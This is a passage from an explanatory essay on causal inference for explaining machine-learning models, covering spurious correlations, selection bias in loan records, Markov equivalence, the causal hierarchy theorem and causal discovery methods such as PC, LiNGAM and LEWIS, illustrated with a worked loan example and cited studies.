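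To test the method, the researchers added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, and the mark matched the label 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of these marks that each method selected:

| Method | Ratings for smell | Ratings for taste |
|---|---|---|
| With the PNS term | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| The same method without it (VIB) | 97.6% | 23.2% |
| Best other method (INVRAT) | 40.3% | 7.2% |

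The PNS term clearly helps, but for smell, more than a third of the marks were still selected. One likely reason is that the method estimates both probabilities with the predictor it is training. If the predictor has already learned to use the comma, removing the comma changes the prediction, so the comma gets a high score. That score falls only when the other selected words are enough to determine the prediction. The method therefore measures what causes the prediction, which indicates what causes the label only as far as the predictor has learned the label's causes correctly.

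Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, explicitly apply PNS to the classifier's prediction. They study classifiers that learn new classes in stages, such as one group of bird species after another. Each stage adds new features and freezes the old ones, so later stages can't correct an early stage that learned only a few easy cues. The method replaces a picture's new features with features typical of a similar class. Training then rewards the classifier for being right with the real features and wrong with the replacements. They report consistent improvements on seven image datasets.

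They score the prediction because, in their causal graph, the class determines the features. Being a heron gives a bird its long legs, so changing the legs in the picture can change the classifier's answer but not the bird's species. Because the researchers make the replacement themselves and hold the picture and its label fixed, an unseen common cause can't bias the score. But a background can still get a high score. If one species always appears over water and a similar one always appears in trees, replacing the features also replaces the background, and the answer changes because of the background rather than the bird.

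### How the sample creates false associations

Two features can be correlated in training data even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Zhang, Chu and colleagues note that biased sampling can link a background to a class in this way. The hospital marks are partly an example. If a hospital puts the same mark on all its scans, the mark can't help predict which of that hospital's patients have pneumonia. The mark becomes correlated with pneumonia when a developer pools scans from hospitals with different rates of the disease.

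Lenders have a particular version of this problem, because they learn who repays only from people who got a loan. Suppose that a loan officer used to lend to anyone who had either taken the course or had high savings. The numbers in the loan example divide all applicants as follows:

| | High savings | Low savings |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 34% | 16% |
| No course | 16% | 34% |

The officer turned away the 34 per cent of applicants who had neither the course nor high savings. Of the borrowers with the course, 68 per cent repaid. All the borrowers without it repaid, because they needed high savings to get a loan. In the lender's records, the course is therefore associated with default, although among all applicants it is associated with repayment.

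A program trained on these records to approve anyone with at least a 75 per cent chance of repaying would reject everyone who took the course and approve everyone who didn't. Of the new applicants it approved, only 32 per cent would repay. Querying this program would correctly show that the course is necessary and sufficient for rejection, even in story B, where the course helps people repay.

Adjusting for the steady job doesn't remove the error. Among borrowers with a steady job, 80 per cent of those who took the course repaid, compared with 100 per cent of those who didn't. Adjustment corrects for common causes, but this false link arises because the data leave out rejected applicants. To correct it, the lender would need to know how the officer chose borrowers, or lend to some of the people the officer would have turned away.

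*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that training a program with a selector and a predictor can introduce a selection effect, which creates a spurious correlation even when the data is clean. For example, the selector might happen to pick full stops from good reviews and commas from bad ones. Both marks occur in every review, but the predictor receives only the selected ones and learns to associate full stops with good reviews. Causal methods that examine only the original data miss this correlation because that data doesn't contain it.

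Attempts to repair a classifier can also introduce spurious correlations. Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on real X-rays and edited versions of them. In outside data, it was better at distinguishing sick from healthy patients for five of six diseases. But each edited scan showed only one added disease, so the classifier learned that diseases rarely occur together and tended to miss one when another was present.

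Another common repair is to rebalance the sample. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with a classifier of abusive online comments that associated mentions of certain groups with abuse. They retrained its last layer on equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments with and without mentions of each group. Accuracy on the category of comments it handled worst rose from 59 to 72 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent.

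The second lender could rebalance its records too, taking equal numbers of people who repaid and people who didn't, both among those who took the course and among those who didn't. The course would then not predict repayment, and a program trained on the new sample would ignore it. In story A, this would remove a feature that has no effect on repayment, but the program would be somewhat less accurate for as long as applicants behave as before. In story B, it would remove a real cause of repayment. The lender's records are the same in both stories, so it can't tell from them whether rebalancing would be a repair or a mistake.

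## Whether observational data alone can settle causal structure

The lender's problem doesn't go away if it records more facts or waits for more applicants. Suppose its files list the course, the job and the savings of everyone who ever applied. Each applicant then belongs to one of eight groups, with these shares:

| | Course, high savings | Course, low savings | No course, high savings | No course, low savings |
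|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| No steady job | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Stories A and B both produce exactly these numbers. In story A, half of all applicants have a steady job, 80 per cent of those take the course, and 80 per cent of those have high savings, so the share with all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. In story B, half take the course, 80 per cent of those get a job, and 80 per cent of those build up high savings, which is 0.32 again. In general, each share is

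- in story A: P(J) × P(T | J) × P(S | J)
- in story B: P(T) × P(J | T) × P(S | J)

The first two factors multiply to P(T, J) in both lines, so both stories give the same eight shares. The bank's decisions add no information, because they match the savings column. With more applicants we could estimate the shares more precisely, but no amount of such data can distinguish the stories, because the shares are the same in both.

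Interventions have different effects in stories A and B. If everyone took the course, the bank would approve 50 per cent of applicants in story A and 68 per cent in story B. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the same point with two chains of three variables that run in opposite directions. If we set both noise probabilities in their equations to 0.2, both chains produce exactly the table above. But if we force the variable at one end to be 1, the variable at the other end is 1 with probability 0.68 in one chain and 0.5 in the other.

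### Graphs that fit the same records

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when two causal graphs fit the same records. They call graphs equivalent if any table that one can produce, the other can produce too. This relation is now known as Markov equivalence, and it holds when the graphs imply the same independences. To check for it, we need to compare only two things:

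- which pairs of variables an arrow joins, whichever way it points;
- which variables are colliders, meaning that arrows point into them from two variables that no arrow joins to each other.

In the loan example, the course and savings are independent once we know whether someone has a job. Among people with a steady job, 80 per cent have high savings whether or not they took the course. Among people without a job, 20 per cent do, again regardless of the course. Three graphs with the same links and no collider imply this independence: story A, story B, and the earlier third story, in which savings help people get a job and the job leads to the course.

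The fourth and last way to point the two arrows is T → J ← S, where the course and savings each help people get a job. This makes the job a collider, and the graph implies that the course and savings are unrelated among applicants as a whole. But in the table, 68 per cent of people who took the course have high savings, against 32 per cent of the others. We can therefore use the records to rule out this graph, but not to choose among the other three.

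*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) illustrates equivalence with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. A graph in which smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer links the same pairs of variables as one in which tar causes both smoking and cancer, and neither has a collider. The correlations are consistent with both graphs, and we reject the second because of what we know about lungs and cigarettes.

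### The same experiments, different counterfactuals

An experiment on the course would distinguish story A from story B. But knowing what happens to a group in an experiment does not settle what would have happened to one of its members.

Suppose a lender tosses a coin to decide whether each applicant takes a course (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Each applicant has a hidden factor U, which is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. In one model, approval is Y = U, so the course makes no difference. In the other, Y = X xor U, so the lender approves an applicant when exactly one of X and U is 1.

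| Model | Hidden factor | Approved without the course? | Approved with the course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = U | 0 | No | No |
| Y = U | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Y = X xor U | 0 | No | Yes |
| Y = X xor U | 1 | Yes | No |

In both models, the lender approves half of the people who take the course and half of those who don't, so every experiment on the course gives the same results. But the models differ for an approved applicant who took the course. If Y = U, her hidden factor U must be 1, and she would have got the loan anyway. If Y = X xor U, U must be 0, and she would not have got the loan without the course. PN is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, the lowest and highest values the bounds allow here.

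Bareinboim and colleagues give a version of this example in which a patient took a treatment and died. In one model he would have died anyway, and in the other he would have lived without the treatment. We can't tell which model is true from a perfect trial that finds no average effect.

The two models need not be so far apart. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, begin with a population in which the cause never matters and change it slightly. In the loan example, half of the applicants always get approved and half never do. Suppose 5 per cent of all applicants move out of each group, so that 5 per cent now get the loan only with the course and another 5 per cent only without it. The approval rate is still 50 per cent with or without the course, but PNS has risen from 0 to 0.05. Moving any other share up to 50 per cent would also leave the approval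 rates unchanged, so the experimental results are consistent with any PNS from 0 to 0.5.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns three levels of causal questions: seeing, doing and imagining. For a given structural causal model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If doing collapsed to seeing, we could predict the result of every experiment from observational data. If imagining collapsed to doing, experiments could answer every counterfactual question. The theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, neither collapse happens.

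"Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution, one that doesn't concentrate probability on particular models, has zero probability of having a collapse. Similarly, a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, although 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers models that have finitely many variables and values and no causal loops.

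The qualification matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Observational data never determine the effects of interventions, whatever the true model is, because we can always construct a rival model that fits the same data but predicts different effects. If the variables in the true model are correlated, the rival can have one hidden factor that sets them all, so intervening on one does not change the others. If they are unrelated, the rival can include an effect of one on another that does not show up in the data.

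A lack of correlation doesn't prove that a cause has no effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't, but giving it to everyone would raise recovery to 75 per cent. Recovery would rise because the treatment helps a quarter of the patients, none of whom currently take it.

In some exceptional models, experiments are enough to answer counterfactual questions. If Y always equals X, experiments show that the outcome always follows the cause, so we know what would have happened in every case. The bank's program, Y = S, is one of these exceptions.

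The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but Bareinboim and colleagues say it is not a general impossibility result. Much of their work is about how to combine records with a causal graph to predict the effects of interventions, as LEWIS does when it adjusts for the job in story A. The theorem also does not measure how far apart the possible answers are. The licorice trial could not determine PN, but it gave an informative estimated lower bound of 0.71. A set of models with probability zero can also include systems that matter a great deal, since engineers deliberately build programs that respond the same way every time.

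### What a test can confirm

Ibeling and Icard prove that an analyst can't show from data that the system she is studying is one of the exceptions. Their proof uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which things lie close to one another.

A hypothesis counts as verifiable if some series of tests meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is true, the chance that the tests accept it approaches 1 as the data grow. When it is false, the chance that they accept it never exceeds a fixed limit. An existing theorem shows that the verifiable hypotheses are those that, when true, stay true after any small enough change in the probabilities. "The bank approves more than half of applicants" is verifiable, because a rate of 60 per cent would still be above half after a small change. "The bank approves exactly half" is not, because no sample, however large, can rule out every other rate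 close to 50 per cent.

Ibeling and Icard show that the models in which experiments settle every counterfactual form what topologists call a meagre set, which contains no complete neighbourhood. However close we get to such a model, there are others nearby in which experiments leave some counterfactuals open. So even unlimited data from every conceivable experiment could not verify that experiments settle every counterfactual.

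So if an assumption is strong enough to let us calculate all counterfactuals from records and experiments, it can't be verified statistically. Ibeling and Icard show that this applies to PN, PS and PNS in particular, and that knowing the variables' order in time doesn't help. In the example with the hidden factor, monotonicity means that the course never causes anyone to be refused a loan. This is true if Y = U and false if Y = X xor U, but the experiments give the same results in both cases.

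An assumption can be reasonable even if no test can verify it. Ibeling and Icard note that researchers sometimes rely on expert knowledge instead. In the loan example, the case for monotonicity has to come from what we know about courses and employers.

### "No causes in, no causes out"

This slogan comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Her book *Nature's capacities and their measurement* (Cartwright, 1994), first published in 1989, opposes attempts in the tradition of David Hume to explain causation in terms of regularities. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, a set of university course notes, sets out her argument. A cause should make its effect more likely among cases that are alike in all the effect's other causes. We can apply this test only if we already know the other causes.

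We also have to know which of them result from the cause we are testing. Dialling a friend's number makes his phone ring, and the ringing makes him pick up. If we look only at occasions when the phone rang, dialling seems to have no effect on whether he picks up, even though it is a cause. Comparing applicants with the same job status in story B is a mistake for the same reason.

Cartwright's main example is the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but can also prevent it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. Women who take the pill may have more, less or the same amount of thrombosis overall, depending on the strength of each effect. Cartwright argues that to separate the effects, we would have to group women by whether they would have become pregnant or produced the chemical without the pill. That requires knowing causal facts about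 individual women as well as general causal laws. She still thinks probabilities reveal further causes if we start with the right causal knowledge.

Pearl makes a similar argument about machine learning. A program that learns from records adjusts itself to optimise some property of those records, such as the accuracy of its predictions. He argues that the choice of property does not matter if the program has no other information about the world. No choice would allow the program to distinguish story A from story B.

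He adds that some graphs can't conflict with any records. Suppose Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. We could then estimate the effect of X on Y by adjusting for Z. But an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the graph implies no independence we could check, and any table of X, Y and Z fits it. The estimate then depends entirely on the graph being right.

Pearl's 2018 argument is about the data, not the program's ability, so it still applies even though programs have become far more capable. Today's language models can often identify which way a causal arrow should point, and Bjøru and colleagues used one to do this. But the text these models learn from includes people's causal claims and reports of experiments, so in Cartwright's terms the causes have already gone in.

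### What records can rule out

Correlations still exclude many causal structures. There are 25 possible graphs for the course, the job and savings if we allow no loops or hidden common causes. Sixteen of them imply an independence that the table contradicts. Another six join every pair of variables and fit the table only if one arrow makes no visible difference or the effects offset one another exactly. If we rule out such coincidences, an assumption called faithfulness, three graphs remain. In all three, any effect of the course on savings goes through the job.

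Sometimes correlations rule out all but one causal graph. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, describes a population in which anxiety and weight are unrelated but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If high blood pressure caused both, or lay between them in a chain, anxiety and weight would be correlated too. So, if there are no hidden common causes, anxiety and weight must both cause high blood pressure.

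When several graphs remain, data on another variable may decide between them. Papineau cites a theorem by Spirtes and colleagues that there are always possible further correlations that would settle the causal order. Suppose a factory opens near half of the applicants and raises the share with a steady job there from 40 to 60 per cent. If jobs lead to the course, as in story A and the third story, 56 per cent of people near the factory should take it, against 44 per cent of the others. If the course leads to jobs, as in story B, the share should be 50 per cent in both places. The lender could check this without running an experiment.

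Hidden common causes weaken this reply. Papineau points out that social class might cause both anxiety and high blood pressure, in which case the correlations would be the same even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure. In the loan example, ambition might lead people both to take the course and to find a job. If half of the applicants are ambitious, and ambition matches each of the other two facts with probability 0.89, the eight shares are the same as before. People near the factory would also take the course no more often than others. The evidence would therefore favor story B even though the course would not help anyone get a loan.

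Dates have the same weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, under some further conditions, the order of events in time can be enough to identify a single graph. If everyone took the course before finding a job and saved only afterwards, only story B would remain. But one of those conditions is that there are no hidden common causes, and ambition could be one that comes before the course, the job and the saving.

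The reply does show that the causal knowledge we put in can be a general principle, such as that correlated things must have some causal connection, rather than knowledge about courses and jobs. But such principles are still assumptions, and they have exceptions. Water levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Papineau once held that causal order is nothing more than a pattern in correlations, but he now rejects that view, partly because of cases like this.

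### Which explanations the result affects

The limits of observational data affect explanations about causes in the world. LEWIS and causal Shapley values need at least part of a causal graph, and the table of applicants fits three different graphs, even assuming no hidden causes. The course's PN is 0 in two of them and at least 0.53 in the third. Finding the active path for an applicant is harder still, because it requires the equations as well as the graph.

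Querying the bank's program avoids the problem, because the analyst sets the inputs herself and can run the program on two versions of the same file. The scores LENS calculates from past records also avoid it, if people read them only as descriptions.

An auditor who can read a log of past decisions but can't run the program loses much of this advantage. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which some combinations of inputs never occur in the data. Several models may then fit the data perfectly but predict different results for interventions. If two of them differ on 40 per cent of interventions, anyone predicting the results from the data alone will be wrong about at least 20 per cent on average if the less favourable of the two models is true. More data of the same kind can't lower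 this minimum.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with pictures of three coloured digits, in which ink hue was correlated with the size of the digit. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on the digit's shape in 26 per cent of cases. Labels based on hue disagreed with the shape labels equally often.

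Running classifiers on chosen edits can reveal what they respond to. Khanzadeh and colleagues begin with a list of possible accounts of a classifier, make an edit for which the accounts predict different results, and discard those that were wrong. They stop when no permitted edit could separate the remaining accounts, which took 13.6 edits per picture on average. The method guarantees correct predictions for all permitted edits only if the original list included a correct account. When a classifier bypassed an internal step that every listed account relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees.

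## Which assumptions and experiments let causal structure be learned

Causal discovery is the attempt to recover a causal graph from data. Researchers in the field accept that data alone can't supply the graph, but they argue that data combined with a few assumptions can, and that an analyst who states her assumptions can defend them. Their methods differ in what they assume and in how much of the graph they return. Most of the methods assume that no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables.

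### Independences and faithfulness

Constraint-based methods look for the graphs that imply exactly the independences found in a table. They need two assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that every independence implied by the graph also holds in the data. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that the Markov assumption follows from describing the variables with a structural causal model whose background factors are independent. The second, faithfulness, is the converse, that the data contain no independence that the graph doesn't imply.

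The PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, has four steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or once the values of some other variables are known.
3. Find pairs without a line between them that both have lines to a third variable. If the third was not among the variables that made the pair independent, it is a collider, so point both lines at it.
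4. Direct any remaining line that would create a new collider or a loop if it pointed the other way.

In the loan example, the course and savings are independent once we know about the job, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Because knowing about the job makes them independent, the job is not a collider, and step 4 adds no arrowheads. The result is course – job – savings, which represents the three graphs that fit the table.

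The algorithm goes wrong when two effects cancel. Suppose the course leads to jobs and jobs lead to savings, but the course fee reduces savings by exactly as much as the jobs add. The course and savings are then statistically unrelated, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Because it did so without controlling for jobs, it treats jobs as a collider, a common effect of the course and savings. This reverses the arrow between jobs and savings, so the graph wrongly shows savings helping people to get jobs.

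Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and in many families of models it has probability zero. But people do build systems that violate faithfulness. The bank's program copies savings into its decision, so once we know the decision, we learn nothing more about the job from savings. If the table included the decisions, the PC algorithm would remove the line between the job and savings. The analyst should run the algorithm on the features alone and add the arrow from savings to the decision herself.

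Near-cancellation is a more common problem, because in a limited sample a very weak link looks like no link. Kugler and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Robins and colleagues that, under faithfulness alone, no sample size is large enough for every possible model. We can fix this by assuming a minimum strength for every link. But Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that, among linear models with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, a surprisingly large share can violate this stronger assumption. The share grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows.

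Kugler and colleagues also find no principled reason for the field to assume faithfulness by default rather than covariance-faithfulness, which applies the same idea to correlations instead of independences. Neither assumption implies the other, and we can't test either.

### What the noise reveals

Some methods can choose among graphs that imply the same independences by using the shape of the noise, meaning the variation that a variable's direct causes don't explain. Suppose that income is 1 unit above or below average with equal probability, and that savings equal income plus luck, which is also 1 or −1. There are four equally likely cases:

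| Income | Luck | Savings | Savings minus income | Income minus half of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The best straight-line prediction of savings from income is income itself. Its error, in the fourth column, is 1 or −1 equally often at every income. The best straight-line prediction of income from savings is half of savings. Its error, in the last column, depends on savings, because it is 0 when savings are very high or very low and 1 or −1 when they are average. The error is independent of the variable used to predict only in the true causal direction, from income to savings.

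If income and luck both followed a bell curve, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data would not show which variable came first. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) therefore assumes that the noise is not Gaussian and that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. One version, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that is independent of the errors left after using it to predict each of the others. It puts that variable first, subtracts its influence and repeats the search among the rest. A regression then selects each variable's direct causes from those earlier in the order, so the method returns a single graph.

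Additive noise models extend the idea to curved relationships. The noise must still be independent of the causes and add to their effect. If neither direction leaves an error independent of the supposed cause, one of the assumptions is false, perhaps because of a hidden common cause.

These methods become unreliable well before the noise is exactly Gaussian. In simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 cases, Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM's accuracy dropped as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution. They know of no theory for calculating how much data DirectLiNGAM needs when the noise departs from Gaussian by a given amount.

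The loan table contains no clue of this kind. If we predict the job from the course, we are wrong about 20 per cent of people who took the course and 20 per cent of people who didn't. Predicting the course from the job gives the same error rates. A bank that recorded amounts instead of yes or no might find such a clue.

### Comparing settings

Another approach compares data from different towns, hospitals or years. It assumes that a change to one part of a system leaves the equations for the other parts unchanged. The relationship between a variable and its direct causes should then be the same in every setting, unless the change acts on that variable itself.

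Suppose that in a second town the council pays for the course, and 80 per cent of people take it instead of 50 per cent. In story B, the course affects jobs in the same way in both towns, so 80 per cent of people who take it still have a steady job. In story A, the course doesn't create jobs, so half of the town still has a steady job. Even if all of them took the course, they would make up only 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent of its students, so the share of students with a job would fall.

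The same comparison would also reveal a hidden common cause. If ambition led people both to take the course and to find work, free places would not create jobs, and the share would fall as in story A. Independence tests within one town can't detect such a cause.

These methods usually identify the direct causes of one outcome rather than the whole graph. They fail if the settings are too alike, and they give misleading results if the settings differ in a way the analyst hasn't noticed. For example, if the second town also had more vacancies, the share of students with a job might stay at 80 per cent even in story A. The analyst therefore has to know which variables the change affected directly.

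### The loan trial

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher makes the change herself. Suppose the bank tosses a coin to decide which applicants take the course. The next table gives the approval rates expected under each story for this trial and for a second trial that assigns steady jobs at random.

| Approval rate among people who | Story A | Story B | Savings → job → course |
|---|---|---|---|
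| Take the course | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| Don't take the course | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Get a job | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Don't get a job | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The first trial distinguishes story A from story B, and it doesn't need to be large. With 100 people in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points in story A, while the expected gap in story B is 36 points. The trial works even if ambition is a hidden common cause, because the coin decides who takes the course. It also doesn't require assuming faithfulness or a particular noise distribution. But it measures only an average effect, so in story B the course's PN could still be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.

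The second trial separates story A from the story in which savings come first, but few banks could hand out jobs at random. Gendron and colleagues give other cases where a trial would be unethical or impossible. It would be unethical to inject people with a drug that has a high death rate, and a country can't both adopt an economic policy and serve as its own control group.

When experiments are costly, their order matters. In each round, the elimination method of Khanzadeh and colleagues uses the cheapest experiment for which the remaining candidates predict different results. They prove that if each experiment has two possible results, separating C candidates takes at least log₂ C experiments in the worst case. The three loan stories therefore require at least two experiments in the worst case. If the course trial gives 68 per cent, only story B is left. If it gives 50 per cent, the job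 trial is needed to distinguish between the other two.

On pictures of coloured digits, this strategy had an average cost of 4.0, where the cost of an edit depends mainly on how far it changes a digit's hue. The average cost was 5.3 when picking at random among edits that separated some candidates, and 33.9 when picking at random among all edits. The true model was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the pictures, and every guarantee for those pictures was correct. For the remaining pictures, 12 per cent of the guarantees were false.

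Random experiments can expose such failures. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, about 30 random experiments give a 95 per cent chance of catching a guarantee that is wrong for one experiment in ten.

A little randomness in the training data can also greatly help classifiers learn causal structure. When Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random hue, classifiers trained on enough pictures disagreed with shape-based labels on 3 per cent of edits, instead of 26 per cent. A lender could add similar randomness by awarding some places on the course by lottery and recording who won.

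### Necessity scores on a learned graph

A user of LEWIS who has no causal graph could give it a discovered one. The table shows the necessity scores under each graph that fits the loan data, assuming monotonicity:

| Feature | Story A | Story B | Savings → job → course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Job | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Savings | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reversing the arrow between the course and the job changes only the course's score. Starting from story A, reversing the arrow between the job and savings changes only the job's score. An analyst using the PC algorithm would have to report all three columns and could be certain only about savings.

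LEWIS can also magnify errors, because it calculates the necessity score by dividing by the approval rate of people with the feature. If a wrong arrow in the causal graph shifts the estimated rejection rate by 5 percentage points and the approval rate is 10 per cent, the necessity score is wrong by 50 percentage points.

Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, measured such errors. They simulated 5,000 cases from a known graph with seven features and an outcome, trained a classifier, and compared LEWIS's PNS scores on learned graphs with its scores on the true graph. These are the average errors for linear data, where 0 is perfect:

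| Graph given to LEWIS | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.003 | 0.361 |
| PC, most favourable directions | 0.063 | 0.098 |
| PC, least favourable directions | 0.095 | 0.119 |
| None | 0.171 | 0.191 |

With uniform noise, which suits DirectLiNGAM, the graph it learned removed nearly all of the error. With Gaussian noise, its graph led to almost twice the error of using no graph. The PC algorithm helped with both kinds of noise, but was less accurate than DirectLiNGAM was with uniform noise. PC left some edges undirected, so the researchers tried the possible directions and reported those that ranked the features best and worst. A user without the true graph couldn't tell which of these directions gave the better ranking.

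With curved relationships and Gaussian noise, no method ranked the features well, and the highest average correlation with the true ranking was below 0.4. Takahashi and colleagues suspect that monotonicity did not hold in this case. They warn that using a learned graph can be worse than using none, and advise trying several methods.

They then applied DirectLiNGAM and LEWIS to credit ratings that Shiga Bank, a Japanese regional bank, had given 14,018 business customers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted whether a firm's rating was high or low from five features: industry, capital stock, number of employees, latest annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. In the learned graph, capital affected both sales and total liabilities and equity. Industry had the highest PNS score, followed by capital, while employees and sales scored lower. Without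 the graph, the scores were smaller, especially for capital, which the researchers say contradicts what is known about businesses.

This shows that the method can run on real data, but nobody knows the true scores for these firms. Industry's top score also comes partly from the researchers' assumption that industry affects every other feature. Capital is by definition part of total liabilities and equity, so the arrow between them reflects bookkeeping as much as a discovery about firms. The researchers also sorted the skewed amounts into ten equally full bins and treated the bin numbers as continuous. Binning spreads each feature evenly over ten levels whatever its original distribution, so it created some of the non-Gaussian shape that DirectLiNGAM relies on.

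LEWIS is also available in lingam, a software library for LiNGAM methods. The library's tutorial, *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, uses 1,000 simulated cases. Its code lists by hand the variables to adjust for, taken from the known graph, and includes no discovery step. Even with the right graph, one result looks odd. In the simulation's equations, the outcome falls slightly as the feature x3 rises, yet x3's highest PNS score, 0.26, is for a rise from its lowest level to the next. The tutorial takes the highest of ten comparisons, calculated from 400 test cases, so this may be due to chance or to a quirk of the classifier.

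### Turning the range for PN into one number

Even when we know the right graph, we can usually only give ranges for PN and PS, because the graph doesn't include the equations. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, obtain single values without assuming monotonicity. They assume instead that what would happen to a variable under one setting of its direct causes is independent of what would happen under any other setting. In story B, this means that knowing somebody would find a job without the course doesn't help us predict whether she would find one with it.

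If the cause acts directly on the outcome, and c stands for the values of the outcome's other direct causes, the assumption gives

PN = Σ_c P(c | x, y) × P(y' | x', c)

Galhotra and Halpern prove that the probability of any counterfactual statement reduces to terms that come from observational data, although the calculation can become very long.

In story B the course acts on approval through the job and savings, so we have to apply the assumption at each step:

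- 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of people would have a job only with the course, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent only without it.
- Likewise, 64 per cent would have high savings only with a job, and 4 per cent only without one.
- The course gets somebody the loan if she is in the 64 per cent at both steps or in the 4 per cent at both steps. The probability is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.4112.

This is PNS. Dividing it by 0.68, the approval rate among people who took the course, gives a PN of 0.60, and PS is also 0.60. Assuming monotonicity gave 0.53.

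The answer depends on how much detail the model includes. If we leave out the job and savings and draw an arrow straight from the course to approval, the formula gives a PN of 0.68. The two results can't both be right, because independence at each step means that 41 per cent of people gain from the course, whereas independence between the course and approval means that 0.68 × 0.68 = 46 per cent do. An analyst therefore has to decide at which level the independence assumption holds, and she can't determine this from the data.

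Galhotra and Halpern consider the assumption reasonable when we can observe all of a variable's direct causes and they screen it off from everything else. This is true of the bank's program but doubtful for jobs, because health and ambition affect whether a person finds work both with and without the course. The assumption also implies that one in five people who would have a job without the course would not have one if they took it. If the bank recorded health and ambition, the assumption would be more plausible among people alike in both.

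### How accurate discovered graphs are

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, tested 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 with randomly generated equations, 100 modelled on practical processes such as lending or health care, and 100 that use scientific formulas. Their main score, F1, combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. These are the average scores from observational data for four of the methods and a control, which puts the variables in random order and predicts each from the earlier ones:

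| Method | Random equations | Practical processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

GIES searches for the graph with the best statistical score. FoundCause is a neural network trained in advance on many systems with known graphs.

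LiNGAM and PC did little better than the control on this measure, and LiNGAM sometimes did worse. But the control's graphs contain many false arrows. On the random equations, they differed from the true graphs in 218 places on average, compared with 110 for LiNGAM and 115 for PC. Most of these systems break LiNGAM's assumptions, and LiNGAM did relatively better on the linear ones.

On 13 real datasets, FoundCause's score fell to 0.21, and the best method, another pretrained network called CDFM, scored 0.39. Some of the errors may be in the reference graphs, which experts drew or inferred from experiments and nobody has independently verified. Better test data are scarce, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists two sources that include real interventions: a network of 11 proteins, and the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices in which a computer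 sets the variables and the causal structure is known.

More observational rows helped only up to a point. In systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. When Li and colleagues replaced 200 of 1,000 observational rows with rows from interventions, the score of TabCausal, a third pretrained network, rose from 0.47 to 0.53 on the scientific formulas but stayed at 0.50 on the random equations. However, 200 rows are few for systems with up to 100 variables.

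### Simulations that flatter some methods

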